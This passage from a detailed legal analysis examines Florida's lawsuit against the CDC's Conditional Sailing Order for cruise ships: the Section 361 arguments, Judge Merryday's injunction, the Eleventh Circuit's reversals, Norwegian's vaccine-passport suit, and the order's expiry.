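The CDC had also used Section 361 to stop landlords across the country from evicting tenants, on the theory that evictions would spread COVID-19. By the time Merryday ruled, other courts had disagreed about whether the statute allowed this. He and Florida's lawyers cited these decisions:

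| Court | Case | Did Section 361 allow the moratorium? |
|---|---|---|
| Northern District of Georgia, 2020 | *Brown v. Azar* | Yes |
| Western District of Louisiana, 2020 | *Chambless Enterprises v. Redfield* | Yes |
| Northern District of Ohio, March 2021 | *Skyworks v. CDC* | No |
| Sixth Circuit, 2021 | *Tiger Lily v. HUD* | No |
| District of Columbia (trial court), May 2021 | *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* | No |
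| D.C. Circuit, June 2021 | The same case, on appeal | Yes |

The courts that ruled against the CDC read the second sentence of Section 361 as a limit on the first. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that entering a property to remove infected material differs in kind from telling a landlord to keep a tenant. The Louisiana court took the opposite view, relying on an earlier decision about a federal ban on selling small turtles.

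The CDC's lawyers also mentioned the turtle ban to Merryday, who wondered whether they were joking. The ban was a better precedent than his reaction suggests, because it covered a whole class of animals and did not depend on finding that each turtle was infected. But turtles are animals, which Section 361 mentions, and the ban regulated one product rather than the daily running of an industry.

Merryday acknowledged that none of the eviction cases involved ships or any other form of transport, but he preferred the reasoning of the courts that had ruled against the CDC and applied it to cruises. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that this was a mistake because landlord and tenant law has traditionally belonged to the states, while ships travelling between countries have long been a federal matter. The department noted that even the judges who rejected the moratorium had accepted the CDC's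 authority in areas of traditional federal control. It also argued that cruise ships could bring in new variants from countries with low vaccination rates, and that the order responded with measures aimed at the virus itself.

The cruise order also targeted the spread of disease more directly than the eviction moratorium did. An eviction spreads disease only if the tenant moves somewhere more crowded and someone there is infected, whereas people catch the virus on a cruise ship and carry it ashore. Testing passengers and isolating the ill is therefore much closer to inspecting a ship than to stopping an eviction.

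Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, had expected the CDC to win easily. In Planetizen's *Coronavirus Litigation*, he said Florida's suit had "negligible viability approaching zero", because the country had a strong interest in stopping passengers from bringing infections home. After the ruling, he told the Miami Herald (2021) that the CDC could "unequivocally" regulate businesses to make international travel safe.

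Merryday accepted that the CDC could inspect ships, hold them temporarily and set conditions for entering port. He objected to how many ships the agency had restricted, for how long and with what conditions. Gostin's argument shows that the CDC had some power over cruise ships, but not whether that power extended to these restrictions.

Later in 2021, in its ruling on the eviction moratorium, the Supreme Court also read the second sentence of Section 361 as a guide to the first. Misrahi wrote that this reading applies "with equal force" to disease from abroad, so the CDC cannot claim a looser standard at the border. The CDC could still win under the same standard, because cruise ship measures are closer than an eviction ban to the measures listed in the second sentence. On this view, it has a good case for requiring testing and isolation, but its authority to keep every ship idle until it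 has a certificate remains doubtful.

### Had Congress already approved the order?

While the case was pending, Congress gave the CDC a new argument for its authority. Foreign-flagged cruise ships sailing between Washington State and Alaska normally stop in Canada because US law requires a foreign stop. Canada had closed its waters to cruise ships, which made these trips impossible. The Alaska Tourism Restoration Act, which became law on 24 May 2021, temporarily lifted the requirement for ships that held a COVID-19 Conditional Sailing Certificate from the CDC.

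The CDC argued that Congress had thereby ratified the order, or approved it after the fact. On appeal, the U.S. Department of Justice added that the exemption would be useless if the CDC had no power to issue certificates. The Act also required ships to follow CDC guidance issued after it passed, so Congress knew that the instructions would keep changing and accepted this.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected the argument. Merryday wrote that Congress can ratify an agency's action but must do so clearly. In the Act, Congress had used the certificate as a convenient way to identify which ships could skip Canada. Nothing in the Act's about three pages showed that Congress had considered the CDC's reading of Section 361.

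Florida's lawyers also pointed out that the exemption ran into 2022, while the order was due to expire in November 2021. They concluded that Congress must have expected certificates to be available whether or not the order was still in force.

Merryday's argument was stronger. An agency can issue a certificate without having the power to punish companies that lack one, and Congress can offer a benefit to companies that have one. The exemption could therefore have worked even if the certificate had been voluntary everywhere else.

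One provision of the Act was more helpful to the CDC. It withdrew the exemption if the agency issued an order under Section 361 requiring the ships to suspend operations. Congress evidently assumed that the CDC might issue another no-sail order and that ships would have to obey it. But the provision did not grant the CDC that power, and what legislators believed in 2021 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1944.

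### The nondelegation claim

Florida also argued that if Section 361 meant what the CDC claimed, it violated the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency without limits. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether a statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test is easy to pass, and the Court has struck down federal statutes on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935.

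At a second hearing, on 10 June, Merryday asked how much risk Section 361 allowed the CDC to eliminate. The agency's lawyer answered that its authority "goes all the way to getting transmission to zero". The agency defined transmission as a single infection from one person to another. Merryday wondered whether the Director could then have banned sex to stop AIDS or syphilis, and he saw nothing in the CDC's reading of the law that would prevent it.

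Merryday also thought that the Supreme Court was about to tighten the test. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court had upheld a sex-offender registration law, but three justices dissented and a fourth signalled that he might reconsider the doctrine in a later case. In his dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether Congress had made the policy decisions itself and left the executive only to find facts. Merryday added other questions, including whether a reader could tell from the statute which activities lay outside the agency's power. No reader could do so under the CDC's reading, and when the agency's lawyer was asked to name a measure it could not take, the lawyer failed to give one.

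The U.S. Department of Justice answered with cases that the Supreme Court had not overruled. The Court had let agencies regulate broadcasting in the "public interest", set "fair and equitable" prices, and write air-quality standards to "protect the public health". The lawyers argued that Section 361 is more specific than any of these because it concerns only the spread of communicable disease across borders. They added that the principle applies less strictly to foreign affairs and cited Gorsuch's own dissent on that point.

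The government had the stronger case under the law as it stood in 2021. Merryday was a trial judge predicting what the Supreme Court might do, and a statute about one kind of danger is narrower than a general instruction to serve the public interest. But his main ruling did not depend on that prediction. Courts prefer to read statutes in ways that avoid serious constitutional doubts, so the CDC's refusal to name a limit to its authority also gave him a reason to choose Florida's narrower reading.

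### Would the same reasoning have reached March 2020?

Several of Merryday's arguments also apply to the first No Sail Order. The order rested on the same two sentences of Section 361, and its central measure, stopping people from boarding, is not on the statute's list. It covered ships as a class, although the CDC had evidence of outbreaks on only some of them. The nondelegation claim would have been the same, as would the historical objection that no federal official had ever stopped an industry's ships nationwide.

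Other parts of Merryday's reasoning would have helped the CDC in March 2020. Many ships were still at sea with passengers and heading for American ports, so they were "arriving carriers" in the ordinary sense. The order's 30-day pause was longer than the old quarantines of five to 20 days, but it was much closer to them than the 15-month restriction was. His complaints about simulated voyages and changing instructions would not have applied, because the CDC had not yet imposed either.

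The major questions argument would also have been weaker against the first order, which exempted companies that had already suspended cruises. A judge would have been reviewing a short pause for the few companies that had not.

The CDC's legal position became harder to defend once the order covered the whole industry, and harder still with each extension. By October the orders had lasted seven and a half months, and many of the ships still in US waters had not recently arrived from anywhere. Under Merryday's reading of the law, the CDC could have defended the first order, at least for arriving ships, as a temporary measure against an immediate danger, but it would have had much more trouble defending the last extension.

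A court might not have ruled in time to affect the first order. After suing, Florida waited ten weeks for an injunction, more than twice as long as the original 30-day pause.

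## What else did the court fault, and what did it order?

Cruise lines had the most to gain from ending the Conditional Sailing Order, but none was a party to Florida's lawsuit, as Cayman Compass (2021) reported. Florida therefore had to show that the order had injured the state itself before challenging how the CDC had made it.

### Why the cruise lines stayed out

In March 2021 Richard Fain, the head of Royal Caribbean Group, called the order "unworkable", according to Cruise Industry News' *Royal Caribbean Chairman Fain* (2021). Arnold Donald, Carnival Corporation's chief executive, said he was "very disappointed" with the CDC's instructions of 2 April but that Carnival was still in talks with the agency, according to Cruzely's *Carnival Corp. CEO Comments on CDC Rules, Vaccines, and Return to Sailing*.

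Representatives of all the major cruise lines appeared with Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, when he first threatened to sue, at Port Canaveral in early April. No cruise line attended when he announced the lawsuit in Miami six days later, and the Miami Herald's *DeSantis sues CDC to get cruises restarted* reported that the suit had surprised the companies. *Cruise Industry Reacts To Florida's CDC Lawsuit* (Norton, 2021) reported that Carnival said its focus was "trying to work with the CDC" and that Norwegian declined to comment on "third-party litigation". CLIA thanked the governor but said it remained focused on talks with the government.

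The companies' position suggests some reasons why they had not sued, although these statements do not explain it. They needed the CDC to approve their port agreements and certificates, and a lawsuit might have damaged their relationship with the agency. They could also afford to wait. Industry analysts told the Miami Herald that the companies had raised enough money to last at least another year without US cruises. By the end of April the talks were making progress. Fain said the CDC had dealt with many of his company's concerns "in a constructive manner", as Fortune (2021) reported, and told investors he now saw "a pathway" back to service, according to Seatrade Cruise News.

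The companies also disagreed with DeSantis about vaccines. Several, including Royal Caribbean and Norwegian, planned to require vaccination for some or all passengers, but DeSantis had just banned businesses from asking customers for proof of vaccination. Norwegian eventually sued over Florida's ban, which it called a "misguided intrusion", according to The Columbian.

DeSantis may have had political motives as well as economic ones. Bob Jarvis, a constitutional law professor at Nova Southeastern University, called the lawsuit "a political stunt" and expected a judge to throw it out. The Miami Herald predicted that Florida would have trouble establishing standing because the order regulated cruise companies, not the state.

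### Florida's losses

To have standing, a plaintiff must show a real injury, past or imminent, that the defendant helped to cause and that a court could at least reduce. A state cannot sue merely to press the personal claims of its residents. Florida relied mainly on losses to its own finances:

- **Unemployment benefits.** Florida had paid about $20 million to former cruise workers since the start of the pandemic. It normally paid less than $500,000 a year to people who had lost cruise jobs.
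- **Sales tax.** The state estimated that it would lose about $82 million a year if cruises remained closed.
- **Ports.** The State of Florida claimed in its complaint that its ports' operating revenue had fallen by almost $300 million, and that the figure would reach nearly $420 million by July 2021.

The CDC accepted the first two figures but denied that they gave Florida standing. It argued that a state could not sue over lost general tax revenue. It blamed the losses on the pandemic's effect on the economy and on the independent decisions of cruise lines, airlines and tourists. It also called any future loss speculative, since ships could be sailing again by mid-summer if the companies complied with the order.

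Judge Merryday replied that the order only had to cause some of Florida's losses, or make them worse. Thousands of people had taken cruises abroad, and he saw no reasonable basis for believing that the companies would stay in port if the order ended. If they did stay, he added, lifting the order would do no harm. He also doubted the CDC's mid-summer date. Rochelle Walensky, the agency's new Director, had answered "I can't" in March when a senator asked her for a timetable for the second phase.

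Florida's evidence was strong enough for standing, which requires only a small injury. Even if the order had caused a tenth of the lost sales tax, that would have been over $8 million a year. The same evidence would be a poor basis for calculating damages. The $20 million in benefits, for example, goes back to March 2020, seven months before the CDC issued the order Florida was challenging.

One larger figure in the opinion is misleading. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited a Federal Maritime Commission investigation for the claim that Florida had lost more than $22 billion and 169,000 jobs since cruise and cargo ships had been unable to sail. Florida attributed only 159,000 jobs to the entire cruise industry in 2019. According to Norton, the Commission estimated the losses from cruises alone at $3.2 billion and 49,500 jobs over the first six months. At that rate,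 the loss after 15 months would have been about $8 billion, so the $22 billion presumably includes large losses unrelated to cruises.

The CDC also argued that Florida lacked standing because Section 361 protects health, not state revenue. A plaintiff under the Administrative Procedure Act must have an interest that the underlying law at least arguably protects or regulates. Merryday called this test undemanding and noted that the Public Health Service Act provides for federal cooperation with states, and that the CDC's regulations require it to assess a state's measures before overriding them.

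### How many claims succeeded?

Florida made five claims, numbered Counts I to V in the opinion. The Network for Public Health Law's *State of Florida v. Becerra, et al* (2021) says the court upheld all five, but the opinion does not support this.

| Claim | What Merryday decided |
|---|---|
| I. The CDC exceeded its authority | Florida was "highly likely" to win |
| II. The order was arbitrary and capricious | Florida was right on two grounds; its other arguments failed or remained "unclear" |
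| III. The CDC delayed unreasonably | He did not decide |
| IV. The CDC skipped notice and comment | Florida was right |
| V. Section 361 delegates too much power | Florida would probably win, but only if the CDC's broad reading of the statute was correct |

He discussed Counts II to IV more briefly because he had already concluded that the order exceeded the CDC's authority. At the end of the opinion, he wrote that Florida was likely to win "at least one, but perhaps not all" of its other claims under the Administrative Procedure Act.

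### Was the order a "rule"?

An agency usually has to seek public comment before making a rule, but not before granting or refusing a licence. The CDC argued that the Conditional Sailing Order merely set conditions for free pratique, which it described as a licence. Merryday disagreed because the order created new duties, applied to cruise ships as a class and governed their future conduct. A company that violated it could face fines or criminal penalties.

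Merryday also inferred that the CDC knew it was making a rule, because it had asked for public comments in July 2020 and had noted that the order would be a "major rule" if it was a rule at all. This is the weakest part of his reasoning, because it gives agencies a reason not to consult the public when they doubt they have to. The order's effect on the companies was enough to make it a rule anyway.

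### Arbitrary and capricious

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", such as one that ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts the agency's own evidence. The judge must not substitute his own judgment for the agency's, and must assess the decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. Merryday therefore had to decide whether the order was reasonable when the CDC issued it on 30 October 2020. That limit defeated or weakened most of Florida's arguments.

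Florida complained, for example, that the CDC had ignored vaccines. Robert Redfield, then the CDC's Director, had acknowledged in September 2020 that regulators would probably approve some by the end of the year. But the first authorisation came on 11 December, six weeks after the order. Merryday thought it reasonable for the CDC not to rely on vaccines whose authorisation and effectiveness were uncertain in October. He found that the agency later responded "remarkably slowly" to vaccination, but held that this did not make the original order unreasonable.

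Florida also pointed to successful cruises abroad. Merryday found it inconsistent that the CDC let Americans take foreign cruises while it restricted domestic ones, but he reasoned that an agency does not have to solve every problem at once. In response to Florida's complaint that the CDC had taken an "all-or-nothing approach", he wrote that the order did set out a path back to sailing and that the months without progress afterwards could support only a claim of unreasonable delay.

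The judge found Florida's argument that the CDC had relied on stale data "more persuasive". The order relied heavily on outbreaks from early 2020, but it also cited recent research and figures up to the day the CDC issued it, including a 4 percent positive rate for crew tests. The judge called Florida's chances on this argument "unclear".

Florida succeeded on two grounds:

- **Vague and shifting requirements.** The CDC had reserved the right to add instructions at any time, and companies risked substantial penalties for breaking them. Merryday concluded that requirements this unclear were likely capricious "by definition".
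- **State and local measures.** Under 42 CFR 70.2, the Director must find that a state's measures are insufficient. The CDC had found them all inadequate because ships travel beyond any one state's jurisdiction, without discussing a single measure that any state had taken. Merryday pointed out that, on this reasoning, the CDC could reach the same finding about a state with stricter rules than its own.

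The first conclusion is open to question. Merryday relied partly on instructions from 2021 to show that the requirements kept changing, although he had just ruled out later developments. He supported the legal point with a dissent by a Supreme Court justice and an appeals court case about cattle grazing. But the order left most of the details for later, so a judge could reach the same result from its text alone.

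The second is more convincing because the CDC had ignored a condition in its own regulation. The No Sail Order of March 2020 had the same defect, since Redfield had not examined individual states' measures then either. But the mistake might not have changed the outcome. The CDC argued that Florida could not identify any adequate system for controlling COVID-19 on cruise ships. Merryday conceded in a footnote that the missing explanation was "arguably immaterial" to the CDC's decision, and left the question open.

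### Unreasonable delay

Florida argued in the alternative that the CDC had unlawfully delayed the return of cruises. Companies had spent months waiting for instructions, which gave the claim some factual support, and Merryday called the CDC's progress from the first phase to the second "glacial". But Florida had devoted only a few lines of its motion to the claim, and Merryday saw no need to analyse it thoroughly because he had already found for the state on other grounds.

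### Notice and comment

To make a rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal with its legal basis, invites comments and responds to the significant ones. Merryday held that the CDC's request for information in July 2020 was not a substitute for this process. The request cited no legal authority and gave companies no warning of the four-phase system. When the CDC issued the order, it summarised some of the comments but answered none, and said that it based its decisions on science "and not on public opinion".

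The CDC relied on an exception that lets an agency skip the process for "good cause", for example if waiting would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. Courts apply this exception narrowly. They have allowed it for airline security measures after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mine safety rules, and flight rules after several fatal helicopter accidents. An agency cannot use it for an emergency created by its own delay.

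Merryday held that the CDC lacked good cause. By October 2020 the pandemic was no longer new, and by his count cruises had been halted for 232 days. The CDC had asked for information more than three months before it issued the order, so it had time to publish a proposal. He also reasoned that the order could not be an emergency measure against infection, because it allowed more risk than the ban it replaced.

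That last point is less persuasive. The No Sail Order was about to expire, and if the CDC had let it lapse while collecting comments, no federal ban on cruises would have remained. The immediate danger was small, however, because on 3 November CLIA, whose members made up 95 percent of the industry, extended its own suspension to the end of the year. The CDC could also have issued a temporary order and taken comments while it was in force. Merryday noted that an emergency rule should last only until the agency can follow the normal process, and in June 2021 the CDC had still not begun that process.

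The CDC argued that any error was harmless, but Merryday thought a proper exchange might have avoided some of the order's faults. He complained that the agency cited evidence that ships were dangerous but none that its measures worked. He also said it never explained why a ship could skip the simulated voyage only if 95 percent of its passengers were vaccinated, when the CDC thought a much lower rate would give a community herd immunity.

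The judge suggested that the technical instructions probably needed notice and comment too, because they imposed new duties. But a comment period could also have hurt the companies, because several of the changes in spring 2021 loosened the rules and could have been delayed as well.

Merryday was more lenient about the earlier orders. He wrote that the CDC might have had good cause to skip the process in the first No Sail Order "and perhaps even in an extension".

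### Could Florida have waited for a trial?

To get a preliminary injunction, Florida needed a good case and also had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. Lost money is usually reparable, because the losing party can repay it after trial. But sovereign immunity prevents plaintiffs from recovering damages from the federal government under the Administrative Procedure Act, so even an ordinary financial loss was irreparable for Florida.

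The CDC argued that Florida's delay of more than five months in suing suggested the matter was not urgent. But Merryday accepted that the state had reasonably relied on the CDC's assurances until the April 2021 instructions. The agency also called Florida's losses insignificant compared with the state's budget. Merryday replied that, by the same logic, a billion-dollar loss would be insignificant to the federal government.

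He gave weight to the risk that the cruise lines would leave Florida for good. The Miami Herald reported that some were already planning to sail from Caribbean ports as early as June, and DeSantis complained that their passengers would spend money in the Bahamas instead of Miami. But moving some ships for a season is far less drastic than abandoning Florida, where the companies had their headquarters and largest home ports.

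### Weighing the harms

Merryday then compared Florida's losses with the danger to public health, and here he could consider events since October. By 11 June 2021, 53 percent of American adults were fully vaccinated. More than 400,000 people had taken cruises abroad since July 2020, and he described the outbreaks on those ships as small and quickly contained. He also expected the companies to keep their own precautions, such as testing and masks, without the order.

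He compared cruise ships with hotels, casinos, stadiums and aircraft, for which the CDC issued only recommendations. Florida had made the same complaint when it sued. Its transport secretary said the policy "clearly discriminates against one transportation method" (Florida Governor's Office, 2021). The comparison leaves out how long people live together on a ship, and the crews who stay aboard for the next cruise.

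The CDC made that argument but supported it poorly. It cited its own modelling, which estimated that if half the passengers were vaccinated and came from a community with a moderate level of infection, the risk of their bringing the virus aboard would fall by only 62.8 percent. Merryday gave the estimate little weight because the agency had not published the model or disclosed its methods. The estimate also did little to support the CDC's argument because several companies planned to vaccinate far more than half of their passengers.

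Merryday was too optimistic about the pandemic. He wrote that infection was "plummeting" weeks before the Delta wave began. He was closer to the truth about cruises, since few people on the vaccinated ships became seriously ill that summer. But those ships were following the CDC's rules, some of them voluntarily, so their results do not show what would have happened without any rules.

### The terms of the injunction

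Florida had asked the court to set aside the entire Conditional Sailing Order, but Merryday granted narrower, temporary relief. He barred the CDC from enforcing the order, and the instructions issued under it, against any cruise ship arriving in, staying in or leaving a Florida port. The order remained binding elsewhere because, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Grants Florida's Motion for Injunction Against CDC Cruise Rules*, the only harm at issue was Florida's. Texas and Alaska had asked to join the case, but Merryday had not yet ruled on their requests. *Texas and Alaska Join Florida Lawsuit Against the CDC* (Montague, 2021) nevertheless treated them as having joined.

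The judge stayed the injunction until 18 July 2021, so the order remained in full force in Florida for another month. After that date, the CDC's requirements would become recommendations there, like its existing guidance for hotels and airlines.

Merryday also invited the CDC to propose a narrower injunction by 2 July. The proposal had to let ships sail promptly and stay within the CDC's authority as he had interpreted it. His interpretation ruled out the certificate system but would probably have allowed rules on reporting illness and cleaning ships. The CDC had to support its proposal with current scientific evidence. If that evidence was not already public, the agency had to disclose the raw data, the methods, and the scientists' names and qualifications.

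Florida would then have seven days to respond before a hearing. If circumstances changed, either side could ask for a new hearing, within 24 hours if necessary. In the meantime, Merryday sent both sides back to mediation, which had already failed once.

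## What happened after the ruling?

The CDC asked Judge Merryday to suspend his injunction while it appealed, and he refused on 7 July 2021. He ruled quickly to give the appeals court as much time as possible before the injunction took effect on 18 July (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2021). Also on 7 July, the government asked the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, for a stay.

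### Two opposite orders in six days

Judges Charles Wilson, Jill Pryor and Elizabeth Branch considered the request. At 11:50 p.m. on Saturday 17 July, ten minutes before the injunction was due to start, they voted 2–1 to grant the stay. They gave no reasons but indicated that opinions would follow, according to the ABA Journal. At least one large cruise company, Norwegian Cruise Line Holdings, had encouraged the court to keep the CDC's rules, according to the Miami Herald's *DeSantis asks Supreme Court to rule on cruises* (2021).

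Florida could not ask the full Eleventh Circuit to reconsider, because that court's rules do not allow it for stays. On 23 July it applied instead to Justice Clarence Thomas, who handles emergency requests from the circuit for the Supreme Court. The Florida Attorney General's Office relied heavily on a vote the Court had taken a few weeks earlier, when landlords asked it to lift a stay that was keeping the CDC's eviction moratorium in force. Four justices voted to lift the stay. A fifth, Brett Kavanaugh, agreed that the CDC had exceeded its authority but voted to keep the stay in place because the moratorium had only a few weeks left.

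Florida argued that Kavanaugh's reason for waiting did not apply to cruises, because the Conditional Sailing Order would run until at least November. It also said that only 12 of the 65 ships under the order had approval to sail, including five in Florida, and that the state was about to lose another summer season.

The Supreme Court never had to rule on Florida's application, because that evening the same three judges withdrew their stay on their own initiative and denied the CDC's request. The Eleventh Circuit (2021) wrote only that the government had "failed to demonstrate an entitlement" to a stay. ABA Journal's *Reversing course, 11th Circuit halts CDC cruise ship safety rules* noted that the court cited one case, a 2009 Supreme Court decision on when courts should grant stays. Under that decision, a court considers whether the applicant is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable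 harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm others, and what the public interest requires. Florida withdrew its application on Monday 26 July, according to Howe.

At least one of the two judges who had voted for the stay must have changed position. Florida's application may have been the reason, because five justices had already doubted the CDC's reading of Section 361. But the new order came so soon after the application that the judges may have decided before they saw it. They may also have thought that the CDC no longer faced serious harm. *U.S. Court Reverses Course (Again) On Florida's Suspension of CDC Cruise Restrictions* (Shepardson, 2021) reported that, before the reversal, CLIA had said ships would keep to the agency's requirements. Lawrence Gostin, the Georgetown professor who had expected Florida to lose, complained that neither the facts nor the law had changed in six days.

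The reversal only let the injunction take effect in Florida while the appeal continued, and the Eleventh Circuit did not require the CDC's full brief until 1 September. Governor DeSantis nevertheless said the case would put federal agencies on "thin legal and constitutional ice" whenever they claimed such sweeping power.

### Why the ships kept following the rules

From 23 July the Conditional Sailing Order was only a set of recommendations in Florida. The CDC gave cruise lines until 5 p.m. the next Monday to declare which of their Florida ships would still follow it. If a company refused or did not answer, the agency would mark its ships "gray" in the public colour code, according to Seatrade Cruise. The label meant the CDC could not confirm that a ship's precautions met the agency's standards.

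Every ship sailing from Florida stayed in, the CDC announced, and CLIA made a similar statement for its members. Travel Weekly's *Florida wins cruise fight, but lines plan to abide by CDC* collected several explanations:

- Richard Fain of Royal Caribbean Group said the process gave his company and the travelling public confidence that cruises were safe.
- Patrick Scholes, an analyst at Truist Securities, thought the companies feared their customers more than the CDC. One large outbreak, or possibly a single death, might put them back where they had been a year earlier.
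- Robin Farley, an analyst at UBS, pointed out that the companies had already fixed their test sailings and restart dates for the next month. Dropping the rules would not necessarily have got ships to sea any faster.
- Farley also noted that the courts had changed the position three times since June. A company that strayed far from the CDC's advice might soon find itself under the agency's orders again.

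Carnival Corporation itself gave a version of the last reason, saying that the legal challenge might not end for some time and that it would follow protocols consistent with the order in the meantime.

The CDC could also put pressure on the companies. It first said it would enforce a separate order, which required masks on public transport, on any Florida ship that left the programme. Ships that stayed in could let vaccinated passengers go without masks indoors. The agency soon dropped this threat, but companies operating from Florida still had to report individual cases of illness and death. The CDC could also still inspect a ship and detain it while the crew dealt with a sanitary problem. Merryday had left these older quarantine powers in place.

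The injunction barely changed how ships operated at first, but the companies might not have taken the same precautions if there had never been an order. They had spent months building their plans around the CDC's requirements, and the agency might have won its appeal. By July 2021 they also had vaccines, which made the rules much easier to follow than they would have been the previous autumn.

Florida's victory mattered more to the companies as protection against another shutdown. Farley thought the ruling made one less likely because the CDC lacked the authority to order it in the near term. Farley also thought the dispute might make the agency more cooperative. Some observers argued that the lawsuit had already pushed the CDC to work with the industry and speed up the restart. The agency did make its main concessions three weeks after Florida sued, but it had also begun twice-weekly talks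 with the companies during those weeks, so the lawsuit's effect is hard to isolate.

### Norwegian against Florida

While fighting the CDC's rules, Florida was enforcing its own ban on requiring proof of vaccination. Norwegian, which wanted every passenger vaccinated, sued Florida's Surgeon General, Scott Rivkees, on 13 July 2021, a month before it planned to resume cruises from Miami. Norwegian Cruise Line (2022) explained that it had considered proof of vaccination necessary for a safe return to sailing.

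The law conflicted with the CDC's programme in practice. Companies could skip the simulated voyage by using the vaccination option, but in Florida they could not require passengers to show vaccination certificates. Florida's application to the US Supreme Court criticised the same option for encouraging companies to turn away unvaccinated children. Scholes sympathised with Norwegian over what he called its "impossible dilemma".

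Other companies got around the ban by asking for proof of vaccination without making it a condition of boarding. Unvaccinated passengers had to buy travel insurance, wear masks indoors and keep their distance from others, WLRN (2021) reported. These extra requirements gave customers a reason to show their certificates voluntarily.

Norwegian argued that Florida's ban violated its First Amendment right to free speech and burdened interstate commerce too heavily. In August 2021, a federal judge in Miami found that the company was likely to win and blocked enforcement against it, so Norwegian could sail with the policy it wanted. The Eleventh Circuit did not reverse that decision until October 2022, by a vote of 2–1, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Norwegian Cruise Line Ltd. et al. v. State Surgeon General*. Mealey's (2022), a legal news service, reported that the majority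 treated the ban as a regulation of business conduct that affected speech only incidentally. The majority also held that Florida's interest in protecting residents from discrimination and invasions of privacy outweighed any burden on commerce.

By then Norwegian had stopped requiring vaccination, and it argued that the appeal was moot. The State of Florida (2022) answered that the company had "merely halted" its policy and could bring it back. The Eleventh Circuit noted that Norwegian had first suggested lifting the injunction and then asked the court to leave it in place. In December the judges refused to dismiss the appeal as moot, again by a split vote. The two sides jointly dropped it in February 2023, according to Mealey's (2023). Although Florida had won the legal argument, the injunction had protected Norwegian for most of the period when proof of vaccination mattered to its business.

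### The last months of the Conditional Sailing Order

Ships returned much faster after June. Two had certificates at the start of that month, and by 21 October the CDC had certified 53 of the 83 ships under the order. The CDC had designed simulated voyages to test each ship, but it had granted only 18 requests for them by then, so roughly two-thirds of the certified ships must have used the vaccination option instead.

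When the agency extended the order in late October, it left the certificate requirement in place but dropped or softened several conditions:

| Condition | October 2020 | From November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cruise | Seven days at most | No limit |
| Outbreak above the CDC's threshold | The company had to end the cruise and cancel later ones | The CDC could end the cruise if the ship met its criteria for "red" status |
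| Application for a certificate | Senior officers signed under threat of prosecution for false statements | No such statement |
| CDC's time to answer an application | 60 days | Five days |
| Ships that wanted to carry more unvaccinated passengers | Full simulated voyage | Shorter procedure for some ships |

The CDC said that it had removed the sworn statement because it intended to make the whole programme voluntary. Many of the other changes had already reached the companies through letters, emails and technical instructions.

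In the extension, the CDC also responded to Merryday's criticism of how it had assessed local measures. It limited the order to states and territories whose health departments did not routinely oversee foreign-flagged ships, but it still did not discuss what each state or territory had done about COVID-19.

The order expired on 15 January 2022, during the Omicron wave. Three days later the government moved to dismiss its appeal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Unopposed Motion to Dismiss Appeal Voluntarily* (2022) is 43 words long and gives no reason. Florida ended the lawsuit on 10 February. The State of Florida's *Notice of Dismissal* (2022) states that the government did not plan to renew the order and that all parties considered the case moot.

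In *AG Moody Wins Legal Battle on Cruise Industry Lockdown* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2022), Attorney General Ashley Moody declared victory over what she called President Biden's industry-wide shutdown. The CDC had shut the industry down and written the Conditional Sailing Order while Donald Trump was president. Moody had won in practical terms, but no court ever gave a final judgment on whether the order was lawful. Merryday's injunction ended with the case, but his opinion still stands because the government dropped its appeal without getting a higher court to vacate it. Other judges can cite the opinion but don't have to follow it.

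The companies then moved to the voluntary programme. The CDC (2022) required participants to accept all its recommendations, including port agreements, daily reports of illness and enough equipment to provide hospital-level care on board. It treated any line that had not replied by 18 February as having opted out, and would mark that line's foreign-flagged ships "gray". Participants also kept their relief from the mask order. Norwegian had announced that it would join before the government dropped its appeal, according to CBS News (2022).

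In *CDC Shuts Down Its COVID-19 Program for Cruise Ships*, Baratti (2022) called the programme voluntary "at least in theory" and suggested that companies had little real choice. Companies did face pressure to take part, since a "gray" label could frighten customers. But a company that left the programme faced no fine and could keep carrying passengers, which was a large change from the year before.

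The CDC loosened the programme in May, when it lowered the share of passengers who had to be vaccinated for a ship to count as "highly vaccinated" from 95 to 90 percent. It ended the programme on 18 July 2022 and stopped publishing each ship's colour status. Fox Business reported that passengers who wanted to know about an outbreak now had to ask the cruise line.

### The Supreme Court's eviction ruling

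The Supreme Court interpreted Section 361 on 26 August 2021, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The CDC's first eviction moratorium had lapsed at the end of July. Kavanaugh had suggested that Congress would have to authorise any extension, but on 3 August the agency issued a new moratorium for counties with high levels of infection. The landlords returned to the Court, which ended the new moratorium in an unsigned 6–3 opinion.

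The majority read the second sentence of Section 361, which covers inspection and fumigation, as showing what kinds of measures the first sentence allows. Those measures deal with the disease directly by identifying, isolating and destroying it, while an eviction affects infection only through later events. Even if the text were unclear, the majority said, Congress would have to grant an agency a power this large in much plainer words. The moratorium covered at least 80 percent of the country and intruded on landlord-tenant law, which normally belongs to the states. The majority also said the CDC's reading had no obvious limit, and asked whether the agency could order free grocery deliveries to the homes of the sick.

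Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. He read the second sentence as adding to the CDC's powers by letting it act on private property, much as the agency's lawyers had argued in the cruise case. He also objected to the Court deciding a hard question in a hurry, without full briefing or argument.

The ruling came six days before the CDC's brief was due in the cruise appeal, and it left the certificate system harder to defend than testing and isolation. The government never explained why it later dropped the appeal. The order's expiry was reason enough, but dropping the appeal also spared the CDC a second appellate ruling against it.

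### The travel mask case

The next large dispute was over the CDC's January 2021 order requiring masks on aircraft, trains, buses and other public transport, and in stations and airports. The Health Freedom Defense Fund, a non-profit group, and two individuals sued in July 2021 in Merryday's federal district. Their case went to Judge Kathryn Mizelle.

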